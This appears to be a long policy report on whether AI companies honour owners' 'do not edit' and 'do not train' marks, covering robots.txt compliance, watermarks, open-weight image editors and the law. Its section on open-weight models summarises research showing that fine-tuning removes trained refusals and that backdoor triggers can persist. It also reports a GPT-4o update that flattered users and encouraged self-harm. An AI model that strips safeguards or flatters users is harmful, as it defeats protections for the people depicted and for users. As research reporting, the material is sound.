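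Content Credentials are a more promising trigger because they are signed records that could also include the owner's wishes. But a record alone doesn't show that the owner objects to editing. A photographer may attach one to get credit for a picture and then open it in Photoshop to retouch it. If Photoshop refused to edit any photo with Content Credentials, Adobe would punish people for adopting the standard.

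A developer that wanted to refuse would need a separate entry meaning "do not edit", and developers would have to agree on what it forbids. It could rule out all editing, only AI editing, or editing by anyone except the owner. Most owners probably want the last, but the editor would then have to check who is uploading the photo. The record's digital signature would help a little because it identifies the signer, but only while the record stayed attached to the photo.

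X and xAI are the clearest example of large AI companies refusing to edit a photo because its owner asked them not to, but they refuse only for replies to @Grok. Photoshop also refuses to open pictures that contain a certain embedded mark, but it does this only for central banks.

The evidence about the other big editors is less direct. OpenAI's account of the safety checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions no detector for owners' marks. MIRAGE got OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's editors to refuse harmless photos, but only by making their filters misclassify the photos as explicit. Neither fact rules out an unannounced check for a watermark or a "do not edit" entry, but such a check would do little for owners because they wouldn't know to use the signal.

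### What a developer gains and loses by refusing

The scandal gave developers strong reasons to refuse sexualized edits. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, describes lawsuits against xAI in three American states. In two of them, the plaintiffs allege that Grok turned their school photos into naked or sexually explicit images. The European Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and argues that the outcome could influence the whole industry's behavior. A European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week her article was published.

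None of this gives companies much reason to look for owners' marks. xAI and X told the Canadian commissioner that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people in the photos, because "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies collect the photos and run the tool as a business, and found that making a sexualized deepfake of someone requires that person's express consent. An opt-out mark cannot meet this standard, because people who have never heard of the mark do not consent by leaving it off. To comply, a company must also refuse sexualized edits of unmarked photos, so a mark would add little protection against such edits.

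A mark would be more useful against edits that are unwelcome but not sexual, such as adding children to a couple's photo or redrawing an artist's picture in another style. A filter cannot recognize these as harmful, because the same edit is fine when the owner wants it. But these edits have caused developers much less trouble than sexual ones. X did not add an opt-out when artists threatened to leave in December 2025. It added one only after months of pressure over sexualized images.

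Even that pressure has had limited success. In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that users could still make fake nudes with Grok. That month, the Canadian commissioner acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards, but found that they had not shown how well these worked. A company that struggles to enforce a rule demanded by regulators on several continents is unlikely to put much effort into one that only photo owners want.

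Refusals can also cost a company business. During the surge in January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, although he did not mention the images and other news may have contributed. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained complaints that Grok users had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission. One user wanted no restrictions at all, and another referred to "a mass cancellation" of subscriptions. A few complaints cannot show how many customers left or why, but some customers evidently pay for Grok because it refuses less.

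Wrong refusals would add to the losses, and developers are competing to make editing easier. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reports that xAI gave Grok more precise editing tools in August, seven months after the scandal. A company that began refusing marked photos would be competing with rivals that advertise how much their editors can change. In March 2025, people whom ChatGPT refused to help remove a watermark could have Gemini remove it for free in Google's AI Studio.

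## Requests to AI companies not to collect or train on marked content

X's option covered a single editor, and few people knew it existed. Website owners have been asking AI companies not to collect or train on their pages since 2023, and these requests are the largest test so far of whether the companies obey marks that other people place on content. Cui, Zha and colleagues collected the instructions that 582,281 popular websites publish for automated visitors in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. About 7% of the sites (42,930) named at least one AI company's crawler, a program that downloads pages from across the web.

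Owners of marked pages ask companies not to collect the pages or train models on them. Honoring a "do not edit" mark is harder, because the company has to refuse an input while a user waits for the result. A company that ignores requests about collection or training is therefore unlikely to honor a "do not edit" mark.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The instructions are in robots.txt, a plain text file that a website keeps at a fixed address. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as a formal standard in 2022. A short file might look like this:

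```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, uses the group of rules under its own name and skips the last group, which is for crawlers that the robots.txt file does not name. One of GPTBot's two rules blocks every address that begins with a slash, which covers the whole site, and the other allows the press kit. Both rules match the address of a picture in the press kit, but the longer match takes priority, so GPTBot may download the picture but nothing outside the press kit.

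Reading a site's robots.txt file takes almost no computing power, and a crawler can hardly mistake one site's rules for another's. But the server will still send a forbidden page to any crawler that requests it. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system".

The file also protects a web address rather than the work itself. If the woman in the holiday photo posts it on a social network, only the network can change its robots.txt file, and a copy on another site comes under that site's rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2024 position paper that robots.txt is incomplete because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. That May, the company promised a tool called Media Manager that would identify the works themselves. According to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025),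 which quotes TechCrunch, the tool had not appeared seven months later, and a former employee did not think it had been a priority.

### Which crawlers obeyed in 2025

Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University ran the most careful experiment, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They changed the robots.txt file on one of the university's busy websites every two weeks and recorded what each crawler did. One version allowed most crawlers into only one section of the site, and another banned them from all of it. The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that complied. Under the full ban, the only permitted request was for robots.txt itself.

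| Crawler | Company | Purpose | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | 31% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Fetching pages for users | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | 0% | 3% |

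Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon had publicly promised to obey robots.txt, and they did so under the full ban. ByteDance had made no such promise and ignored the file. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier, smaller study with the same result, in which six AI crawlers obeyed the file, as their operators had promised. ByteDance had made no promise for its crawler, Bytespider, which did not obey.

Apple's low score is probably misleading. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler if a file mentions that crawler but not Applebot. The Duke file allowed Google's crawler, so Applebot may have been following that policy.

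The partial ban worked much less well on OpenAI's two crawlers. Cui and colleagues saw something similar in March 2025. They set up a server that permitted ChatGPT-User to read everything except one folder, then asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that folder. The server logged ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page. Perhaps OpenAI's software treated anything short of a full ban as permission, but neither group tested this.

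Crawlers also choose the names they report, so a scraper could make OpenAI look worse by pretending to be GPTBot. A scraper that gives no recognizable name avoids every rule aimed at AI companies. In the Duke experiment, browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use, complied with the full ban in only 1% of their requests.

### Whether forbidden text still reaches the models

Cui and colleagues also looked for forbidden content in the models themselves. They took sentences from sites that block AI crawlers and asked each model to produce the next sentence. Out of 1,796 attempts, Gemini 1.0 Pro came very close to the original 112 times and Claude 3 Haiku 95 times.

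This is weak evidence that the companies broke the rules. The prompts for these models included words from the sentence being tested, which made a close match easier. The sentences also dated from before May 10, 2023, and sites could not have blocked GPTBot by name until OpenAI announced it that August. A later block does not remove text that a model has already learned.

Text that a site has barred from AI training can also reach a model through a dataset someone else collected. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, downloads much of the web with a crawler called CCBot and distributes the results for free. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for CCBot conflicted with its rules for an AI company's own crawler. FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, contained 197,151 pages from 75 sites whose written policies prohibit AI training. Anyone can download FineWeb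 and train on it without visiting the original sites or reading their robots.txt files.

### Agents that fetch a page for a user

When someone asks ChatGPT about a web page, the ChatGPT-User bot downloads the page immediately so that the model can answer. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that visits by bots that retrieve pages for answers rose by about 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while crawling for training fell by about 15%.

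Most of the figures on how these agents treat robots.txt come from TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the share at the end of 2024. TollBit's data for the first half of 2026 cover 3,906 publishers. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, about 15% of the page-fetching agents that TollBit identified on European sites reached forbidden pages. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name.

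TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots, so it benefits if they conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. It also found that bots ignored the file nearly three times as often at the typical European site as at the typical North American one. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* notes that Cloudflare and DataDome, which also track bots, do not consistently see AI scraping hit Europe harder. But OpenAI does not dispute that bots can ignore robots.txt, since its documentation warns that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

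OpenAI's reason for not holding ChatGPT-User to robots.txt is that a user asked for the page. This treats ChatGPT like a web browser, which does not check robots.txt either. Perplexity gives the same reason for its own agent. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would obey the file, and that in March 2026 Google took a similar position on user-requested visits. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

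The comparison with a browser is reasonable for the user, because people may choose any tool to read a public page, but it is less fair to the publisher. Browser users see the advertisements and may click on another article, while chatbot users usually read only the answer. TollBit counted one human visit from AI apps to European sites for every 179 visits by AI bots.

OpenAI's reasoning would also excuse a company that ignored "do not edit" marks, because a user requests every edit. xAI and X similarly argued to the Canadian privacy commissioner that users bear primary responsibility for what Grok produces.

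### Blocking in place of asking

Publishers have begun to block bots at the server. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this for agents that fetch pages for users, since most of them ignore robots.txt. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. Since September 15, 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and user agents such as ChatGPT-User from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

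Blocking AI crawlers can hurt the site's owner. PPC Land describes a study by Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked them through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Fox warns that choosing "Block" for AI training in Cloudflare's settings also blocks Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers. Even so, more publishers are blocking bots by default, according to Deck (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*.

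Publishers can block an agent because it has to request the page from their server. A woman who posts a holiday photo can't block an image editor this way, because a stranger who has saved the photo can upload it without contacting her website or social network again.

### "Do not train" entries in the file

A mark inside the file would at least travel with the photo. Early versions of the Content Credentials standard included an entry where creators could allow or forbid four uses of a file: data mining, AI training, generative AI training, and AI inference. C2PA later dropped the entry from its main standard, and the separate Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains the entry.

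"Inference" here means giving the file to a trained model as input, so forbidding it is nearly the same as saying "do not edit". It would also forbid a model from describing the photo to a blind person, which few owners would want.

Adobe's Content Authenticity app lets creators attach a preference about AI training to their work. OpenAI and Google belong to C2PA, but neither seems to have promised to check for this preference before training. A developer that did check would miss the preference on any photo whose metadata a website had removed.

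Publishers rarely use the newer alternatives to robots.txt. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, found 194 news publishers that block GPTBot in robots.txt. Of these, 86% also block ClaudeBot, but only 4% have added a separate file that reserves their rights under European law. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research with a similar finding about NoAI, a tag for web pages. New marks often have this problem because owners don't bother with a mark that no crawler reads, and AI companies have little reason to read one that hardly anyone uses.

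### Digimarc's offer to AI developers

Digimarc, the company that wrote the banknote detector, tried to solve the problem of lost metadata with a watermark. In September 2023, it announced Validate, a service that hides a copyright notice in a picture's pixels (Digimarc, 2023). AI developers would run Digimarc's detector on their training data and leave out the marked pictures.

The company argued that this would spare developers lawsuits over copyrighted material. It also told creators that the watermark would support a claim under Section 1202(b) of the US copyright statute, which covers the removal of copyright information. These two arguments work against each other, because a developer that ran the detector and trained on a marked picture anyway would leave evidence that it knew the picture was copyrighted. Some developers may therefore have preferred not to run the detector.

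No major AI developer seems to have adopted the detector. Digimarc's *SAFE™ Detection Software and Services* mentions "a growing number of partners", including machine learning systems, but does not name any.

| | Banknotes | Copyrighted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked companies to detect the mark | Central banks | Digimarc |
| Who paid for the mark | Central banks | Each creator or publisher |
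| What the detector cost companies | Nothing | Digimarc did not publish a price |
| What companies risked by refusing | Trouble with 27 central banks, possibly a law | Lawsuits they already faced |

The technology was similar in both cases, and Digimarc had two decades of experience by the time it approached AI companies. But this time it had no backer like the central banks.

In *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*, a statement to four US senators, Digimarc's chief executive McCormack (2023) cited the work for the central banks and conceded that not every AI company would detect watermarks. McCormack wanted makers of phones and computers to build in the detector through a software update, which could reach billions of devices within weeks. This detector would notify people who viewed a marked picture, but it would not stop a company from downloading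 the picture to a server and training on it.

### Canary strings in test datasets

AI developers have a much better reason to obey canary strings, which protect the developers' own test results. If a model has seen a test's questions and answers during training, its score is meaningless. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, therefore include a notice that the data should never appear in training data, followed by a long, unique identifier. A developer can search its training data for the identifier and delete every document that contains it.

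Asking AI companies not to train on marked content has not worked reliably. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of the BIG-bench test had got into the model's training data by mistake, and it left the test out of its published results. Researchers later found that an early version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recite the identifier that marks BIG-bench's files.

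A model that recites the canary string has not necessarily seen the test questions, since people also quote the string in papers and online discussions. But a complete filter would have removed those pages too, so the developers either did not filter for the string or missed some copies. Both companies' training crawlers obeyed a full ban in the Duke experiment, but a canary string depends on someone remembering to search for it each time the company assembles its training data. A developer can easily forget, even when the search takes little effort and is in its own interest.

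### The shared opt-out at the IETF

The IETF has been working on a common vocabulary for AI preferences for nearly two years, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Early on, the group had difficulty deciding what content owners should be able to forbid. The IETF explains in an update that banning "AI" as a tool makes little sense when search engines use it at almost every step. The group therefore focused on purposes, such as training a model.

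On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft that would let a site write one set of rules for training, under the name `__usage_ai-training`, instead of a separate set for each company's crawler. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would follow it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027, and Google early that year. Anthropic has begun building support but has not given a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises support "in the coming months". Meta has not committed to following the draft, and the IETF has not approved it.

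Competing companies have therefore agreed to read a single mark, and a "do not edit" mark would need the same kind of agreement. But each company still decides how its own service responds to the mark. At Google, the mark will also keep a site's pages out of some Gemini answers that draw on the web, so a publisher cannot use it to refuse only training.

Sites will also have to add the new rules themselves. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that a general ban on all crawlers does not count as a training preference. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found such a ban on 27.2% of leading sites. The ban should still keep out crawlers that obey robots.txt, but it won't express a preference about copies that a company gets elsewhere.

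*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports criticism of the draft from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless the owner opts out. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls it "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister's objection is more serious for owners who do opt out, since the FineWeb pages show how their work can still reach a model.

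Abu-Fadel also reports that only 0.15% of about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days were for robots.txt. This low share doesn't show that the crawlers checked the file too rarely. It amounts to 1.5 million requests across slightly more than 50 publisher properties, or perhaps a thousand a day for each, and a crawler needs to check the file only about once a day.

### The copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice

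These marks also have some legal effect in the European Union. EU copyright law allows text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right in a machine-readable way, according to a survey of robots.txt files by the web-scraping company Thunderbit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns this rule into more specific commitments. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers when they collect training data.

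Signatories also promise to obey other suitable machine-readable marks, including metadata in the file, if a standards body has adopted the mark or if it is technically up to date and owners already use it widely. This promise could help a "do not train" entry more than improving the entry further would. IETF approval would therefore make it harder for a signatory to ignore the new opt-out.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Its commitments on marks cover the collection of training data, so a signatory could obey all of them and still edit any photo a user uploads.

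### Why companies obey some marks and ignore others

Companies obey robots.txt most reliably when they are collecting training data, have publicly promised to comply, and lose little by doing so. One website is a tiny part of a training set, and no customer notices that it is missing. A publisher can also check its server logs for violations and use the logs to embarrass a company that breaks its promise, or as evidence in court.

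OpenAI withdrew its promise to obey robots.txt for the agent that fetches pages while a customer waits, although the file and the effort needed to read it were the same. Anthropic kept its promise for its own agent, so a company can obey in this situation if it accepts that some users will not get the page they asked for. Obeying Digimarc's watermark would not have inconvenienced customers, but developers would have had to add an outside company's detector, and no government or major customer insisted that they do so.

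Honoring a "do not edit" mark has two disadvantages for the company: it would have to run a new detector and then turn away a customer. The woman in the photo would find it hard to catch a company that ignored her mark, because she has no server log and may never see the edited picture.

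## Open-weight models and the limits of built-in refusals

Even a company that wanted to honor a "do not edit" mark could guarantee that its model would do so only on its own servers. Once it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model at home and decide whether to honor the mark.

How much protection remains depends on where the developer put the refusal. A rule enforced in the developer's own product does not come with the download, and people who run the model themselves can leave out a moderation filter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that leaving it out is trivial. A refusal trained into the weights reaches everyone who downloads them, but people can undo any such safeguard with enough further training. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make undoing it too much trouble.

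Only one person has to disable a model's safeguards, because they can share the altered model with everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because users keep their own copies. A developer that adopted a protective signal next year could build it into new models, but not into the copies of older ones that people already have.

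### How long trained refusals last

By 2023, researchers had found that a little further training could suppress a language model's refusals, even when the user only wanted to adapt the model to a harmless task. Other researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses, and often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that in independent tests the best defenses last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defense that lasted for thousands of steps.

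In *TamperBench*, the broadest test so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight language models to nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination of model and method. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. They counted an altered model only if it lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a compliant but incompetent model poses little threat.

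At least one method raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 for every model. The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. All 21 were language models, and image editors do not seem to have undergone a comparable test. But the result gives little reason to expect a refusal to last in a public image editor if somebody wanted to remove it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes tamper-resistant training as promising but hard to make robust. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons, for example, and restoring that knowledge is harder than removing a refusal.

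Filtering a model's training data may leave it unable to supply instructions for making a weapon, but it would not help with protective signals. A model that can edit ordinary photos can also edit marked ones, because the mark hardly changes the picture. The developer can only teach the model to refuse, and refusal is the kind of behavior that further training removes most easily.

### Hidden triggers may last longer

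Unlike a general refusal, a protective backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger, so people who adapt a model to a new purpose may leave it in place without noticing. The best evidence comes from research on malicious backdoors, whose designers also want them to survive further training.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, a 2025 study of small language models, compared several ways of training a trigger into them. After further training on clean data, an ordinary trigger lost all of its effect in one model and kept less than 5% in another. A stronger version kept up to 91% in the smallest model but 4% in a model three times as large. A trigger optimized to last kept nearly all of its effect at every size tested.

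For image generators, *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that further training gradually weakened a trigger. The trigger lasted better under LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, than when the researchers retrained the whole model. Hobbyists often use LoRA to teach a generator a new drawing style, so a carefully designed protective trigger might survive in many of the versions they share.

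These results are encouraging only if users do not know about the trigger or do not mind it. A developer that offered protection to photo owners would have to announce it, whereas the designer of a malicious backdoor keeps it secret. Anyone who wanted an unrestricted editor would therefore know what to remove.

### GuardDoor in a public model

Zeng and colleagues describe a company publishing its editor with the GuardDoor response trained only into the image encoder. This design makes sense for a model on a company's server, where users cannot change the encoder. In a public model, users can remove the protection by replacing that one part, and the original encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the editor they tested, was already public. They tested what happens when someone compresses or cleans a marked photo, but not when someone changes the model, so GuardDoor's high scores apply to the unmodified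 editor.

A developer starting with a new editor could avoid publishing an unprotected encoder. It could also keep the encoder on its own server and release only the rest of the model, which Casper and colleagues call split deployment. Splitting a diffusion model can slow it down, because the two parts may have to exchange data at every step of generating a picture. Keeping only the encoder on the server should cause less delay, because the encoder processes the uploaded photo once.

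But Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small private portions of a model, at least in the small models researchers have studied. Users would also have to send every photo to the company, and many people run a model at home to avoid this. Strictly speaking, a model with a private portion would no longer be open-weight, because nobody could run all of it independently.

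### The open-weight editors of 2026

The best open-weight editors are now good and run on ordinary gaming computers, so leakage matters more than it would if they were much worse than commercial ones. Two of the main developers are Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.

| Editor | Released | Parameters | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Dev | November 2025 | 32 billion | Non-commercial |
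| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | By February 2026 | 9 billion | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | By February 2026 | 4 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | September 2026 | 7 billion | No longer Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | FLUX Kommunity License |

Qwen-Image-2.1 generates and edits pictures with a single model. Citing the model's documentation, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Modell-News* that it can combine up to ten reference images while keeping a person recognizable. Martindale (2026) writes in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that the model produces a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. In Alibaba's own tests, it beat Google's image model Nano Banana 2.0.

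Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes an editor that needs only 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and takes under nine seconds per picture on a midrange card. In the company's own tests, it ranked above larger open-weight models and two commercial ones, including the company's own FLUX.2 Pro. It scored 70 points higher for editing than FLUX.2 Klein 9B on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and converts a difference in points into an expected share of wins:

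1 / (1 + 10^(−70/400)) ≈ 0.60

People comparing the two editors' results would prefer the new editor's about 60% of the time, a clear improvement for a smaller model released within a year of its predecessor.

Commercial editors are improving too. Google has since replaced Nano Banana 2.0 with version 2.1, and on December 3 Black Forest Labs released a commercial model that outranks it in third-party ratings, according to the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). The best open-weight editors therefore seem roughly level with slightly older commercial ones, although most of these comparisons come from the companies that make the models.

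A slightly older model is usually good enough for someone who wants to abuse a photo. Grebe and colleagues ran FLUX.2 on 300 unprotected editing tasks, of which 100 were harmless, 100 would have damaged somebody's reputation and 100 involved graphic violence. Human raters judged 267 of the results successful, so at least 167 of the 200 harmful edits succeeded, even if all the harmless ones did.

Current image editors also take less skill to use. Huang and colleagues explain that older methods for putting a particular person into new pictures required separate training on photos of that person. Recent editors, including Qwen's, need only one photo and a written instruction.

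### What the licenses and built-in safeguards cover

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that the company removed pornographic images from its training data, then trained its models to resist requests for sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It hired the testing company Cinder to try nearly 4,000 prompts on FLUX.2 and on competing open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. FLUX.2 produced less than a tenth as many forbidden images as the other models. The safety training had reduced the number of such images by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions.

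A developer will sometimes build protection into a model that it gives away. But these safeguards concern what a picture shows, and the company lists none that detects an owner's mark. It also acknowledges that the tests did not measure what happens when someone modifies the model. It expects FLUX.2's safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of competing models. That may be true, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a determined person could still circumvent them.

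Black Forest Labs adds some protection through the licenses for its most capable open-weight models, which prohibit unlawful uses and require filters. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require businesses that run certain FLUX models themselves to maintain content filtering. The company could also require these businesses to detect protective signals, much as the companies behind the Blu-ray license required manufacturers to detect Cinavia. An open-weight developer could use such terms to extend a refusal to many commercial services built on its model, even though it doesn't run them.

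Enforcing this against private users would be much harder, because the company cannot see what they do at home. The license for FLUX.2 Klein 4B, Apache 2.0, also allows almost any use. The model's documentation, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists non-consensual intimate images among the forbidden uses, but then states that nothing in the document restricts the license. Alibaba has dropped Apache 2.0 for its newest image model, but people can still use older Qwen models they obtained under that license.

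### Which tools abusers use

The evidence differs by type of abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite work from 2024 and 2025, including a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that combats such material online. This is probably in part because commercial services try especially hard to refuse these requests. People willing to commit a serious crime may also be more willing to install unfamiliar software.

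The Grok scandal suggests that built-in refusals could still reduce casual abuse of adults' photos, even though open-weight models are available. Open-weight image models had existed for years, but sexualized images appeared in the millions only when people could get one by replying to a post on X. During the surge, @Grok posted far more of them than the other leading sites did.

This comparison understates the use of open-weight models, since pictures people make at home leave no public record. Some of the other sites may also have run open-weight models on their own servers. A visitor to such a site needs no technical skill and may not know which model it uses.

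### How many harmful edits a mark would stop

A hypothetical calculation shows how much difference leakage makes. Suppose that 20% of the photos people try to edit harmfully carry a mark and that detectors catch 90% of the marks. Suppose also that 80% of the attempts take place on systems that obey the mark, and that half of the people who meet a refusal give up. The others find another way to make the edit. Then

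share of harmful edits stopped = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.072

or 7.2%. Halving any of the four numbers would halve the result, but some of them could plausibly vary much more than others. The table changes one number at a time.

| Number changed | Low value | Edits stopped | High value | Edits stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targeted photos with a mark | 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Share of marks detected | 0.6 | 4.8% | 0.99 | 7.9% |
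| Share of attempts on obeying systems | 0.3 | 2.7% | 0.95 | 8.6% |
| Share of refused users who give up | 0.1 | 1.4% | 0.9 | 13.0% |

The share of photos with a mark matters most. With the other numbers unchanged, the result would rise to 36% if every targeted photo carried a mark, but only to 9% if every system obeyed the mark. Better detectors would make the least difference, even though much of the technical research focuses on making marks harder to remove.

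A share of 20% may well be optimistic. About 7% of popular websites name an AI crawler in their robots.txt files, and if people marked their photos at the same rate, the scheme would stop 2.5% of harmful edits. A phone maker could raise the share by marking every photo automatically. At 90%, the scheme would stop about 32% of harmful edits, but editors would then refuse to edit most people's own pictures unless they could tell the owner from a stranger.

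The share of attempts made on systems that obey the signals would probably fall over time as people learned which editors to avoid. If it fell from 80% to 40%, the scheme would stop only 3.6% of harmful edits.

The woman in the holiday photo has already marked it, so the chance that the scheme stops any one stranger is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. That is much better than the average for everyone, but one stranger succeeding may be enough to harm her. If three strangers tried independently, the chance that the scheme would stop all three is 0.36³, or about 5%.

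### Whether friction is enough

Those who think leakage defeats the scheme can point out that a refused user can now easily switch editors. In 2003, someone blocked by Photoshop could install GIMP, and the stranger with the holiday photo can do much the same with a FLUX model. Someone with a grudge against the woman is likely to keep trying, and needs to learn the other editor only once. If another site offers an unrestricted editor, the stranger doesn't have to install anything.

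However, most people who misuse a convenient tool may not be motivated enough to look for another. Grok posted considerably fewer sexualized images after X restricted it in January 2026. This only partly supports the argument, because nobody tracked whether the refused users went elsewhere. The 50% in the calculation is therefore a guess, and the true share may differ greatly between bored teenagers and vengeful former partners.

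Image editors are also becoming easier to run at home. The basic version of FLUX.2 Klein 4B needed about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, while a compressed version of the larger and better FLUX 3 Image Klein needs 8. Black Forest Labs promotes the new model as a way for consumers to edit pictures on their own laptops. A scheme that relies on editors being hard to run at home will probably protect fewer people each year.

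Friction seems more likely to deter casual abusers than determined ones, and casual abuse made the Grok scandal so large. If the invented 7.2% reduction had applied to the 1.8 million sexualized images in the New York Times estimate, there would have been about 130,000 fewer. But a filter that refuses all sexualized edits of real people creates the same friction without requiring anyone to mark a photo.

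Leakage is a bigger problem for the woman than for a company deciding whether to obey her mark. She is harmed whichever editor the stranger uses, while the company mainly has to answer for pictures made with its own editor. If it refuses, it may lose some customers to open-weight editors, but it can still avoid blame. Adobe has likewise kept its banknote detector even though GIMP has none.

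## What the law requires of AI developers

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require an AI developer to refuse an input because it carries a protective mark. The closest laws make companies mark their models' output, remove intimate pictures after publication, or keep tools that digitally undress people off the market. New York and California have passed laws to make 3D printers refuse gun designs, but these depend on the object's shape rather than a mark, and neither state's requirement has taken effect.

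The closest proposal is the COPIED Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, though neither version seems to have become law. If a copyrighted work carries provenance information, the bill would forbid anyone to knowingly use it to train an AI system or generate altered content for a commercial purpose without the owner's consent. If the holiday photo had Content Credentials, a commercial editor might have to refuse it. But a company that never read the metadata could argue that it did not know about them. Consent would also have to come from the copyright owner, who is usually the photographer and not the woman in the picture.

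| Law | What companies must do | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark AI outputs | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for older systems) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
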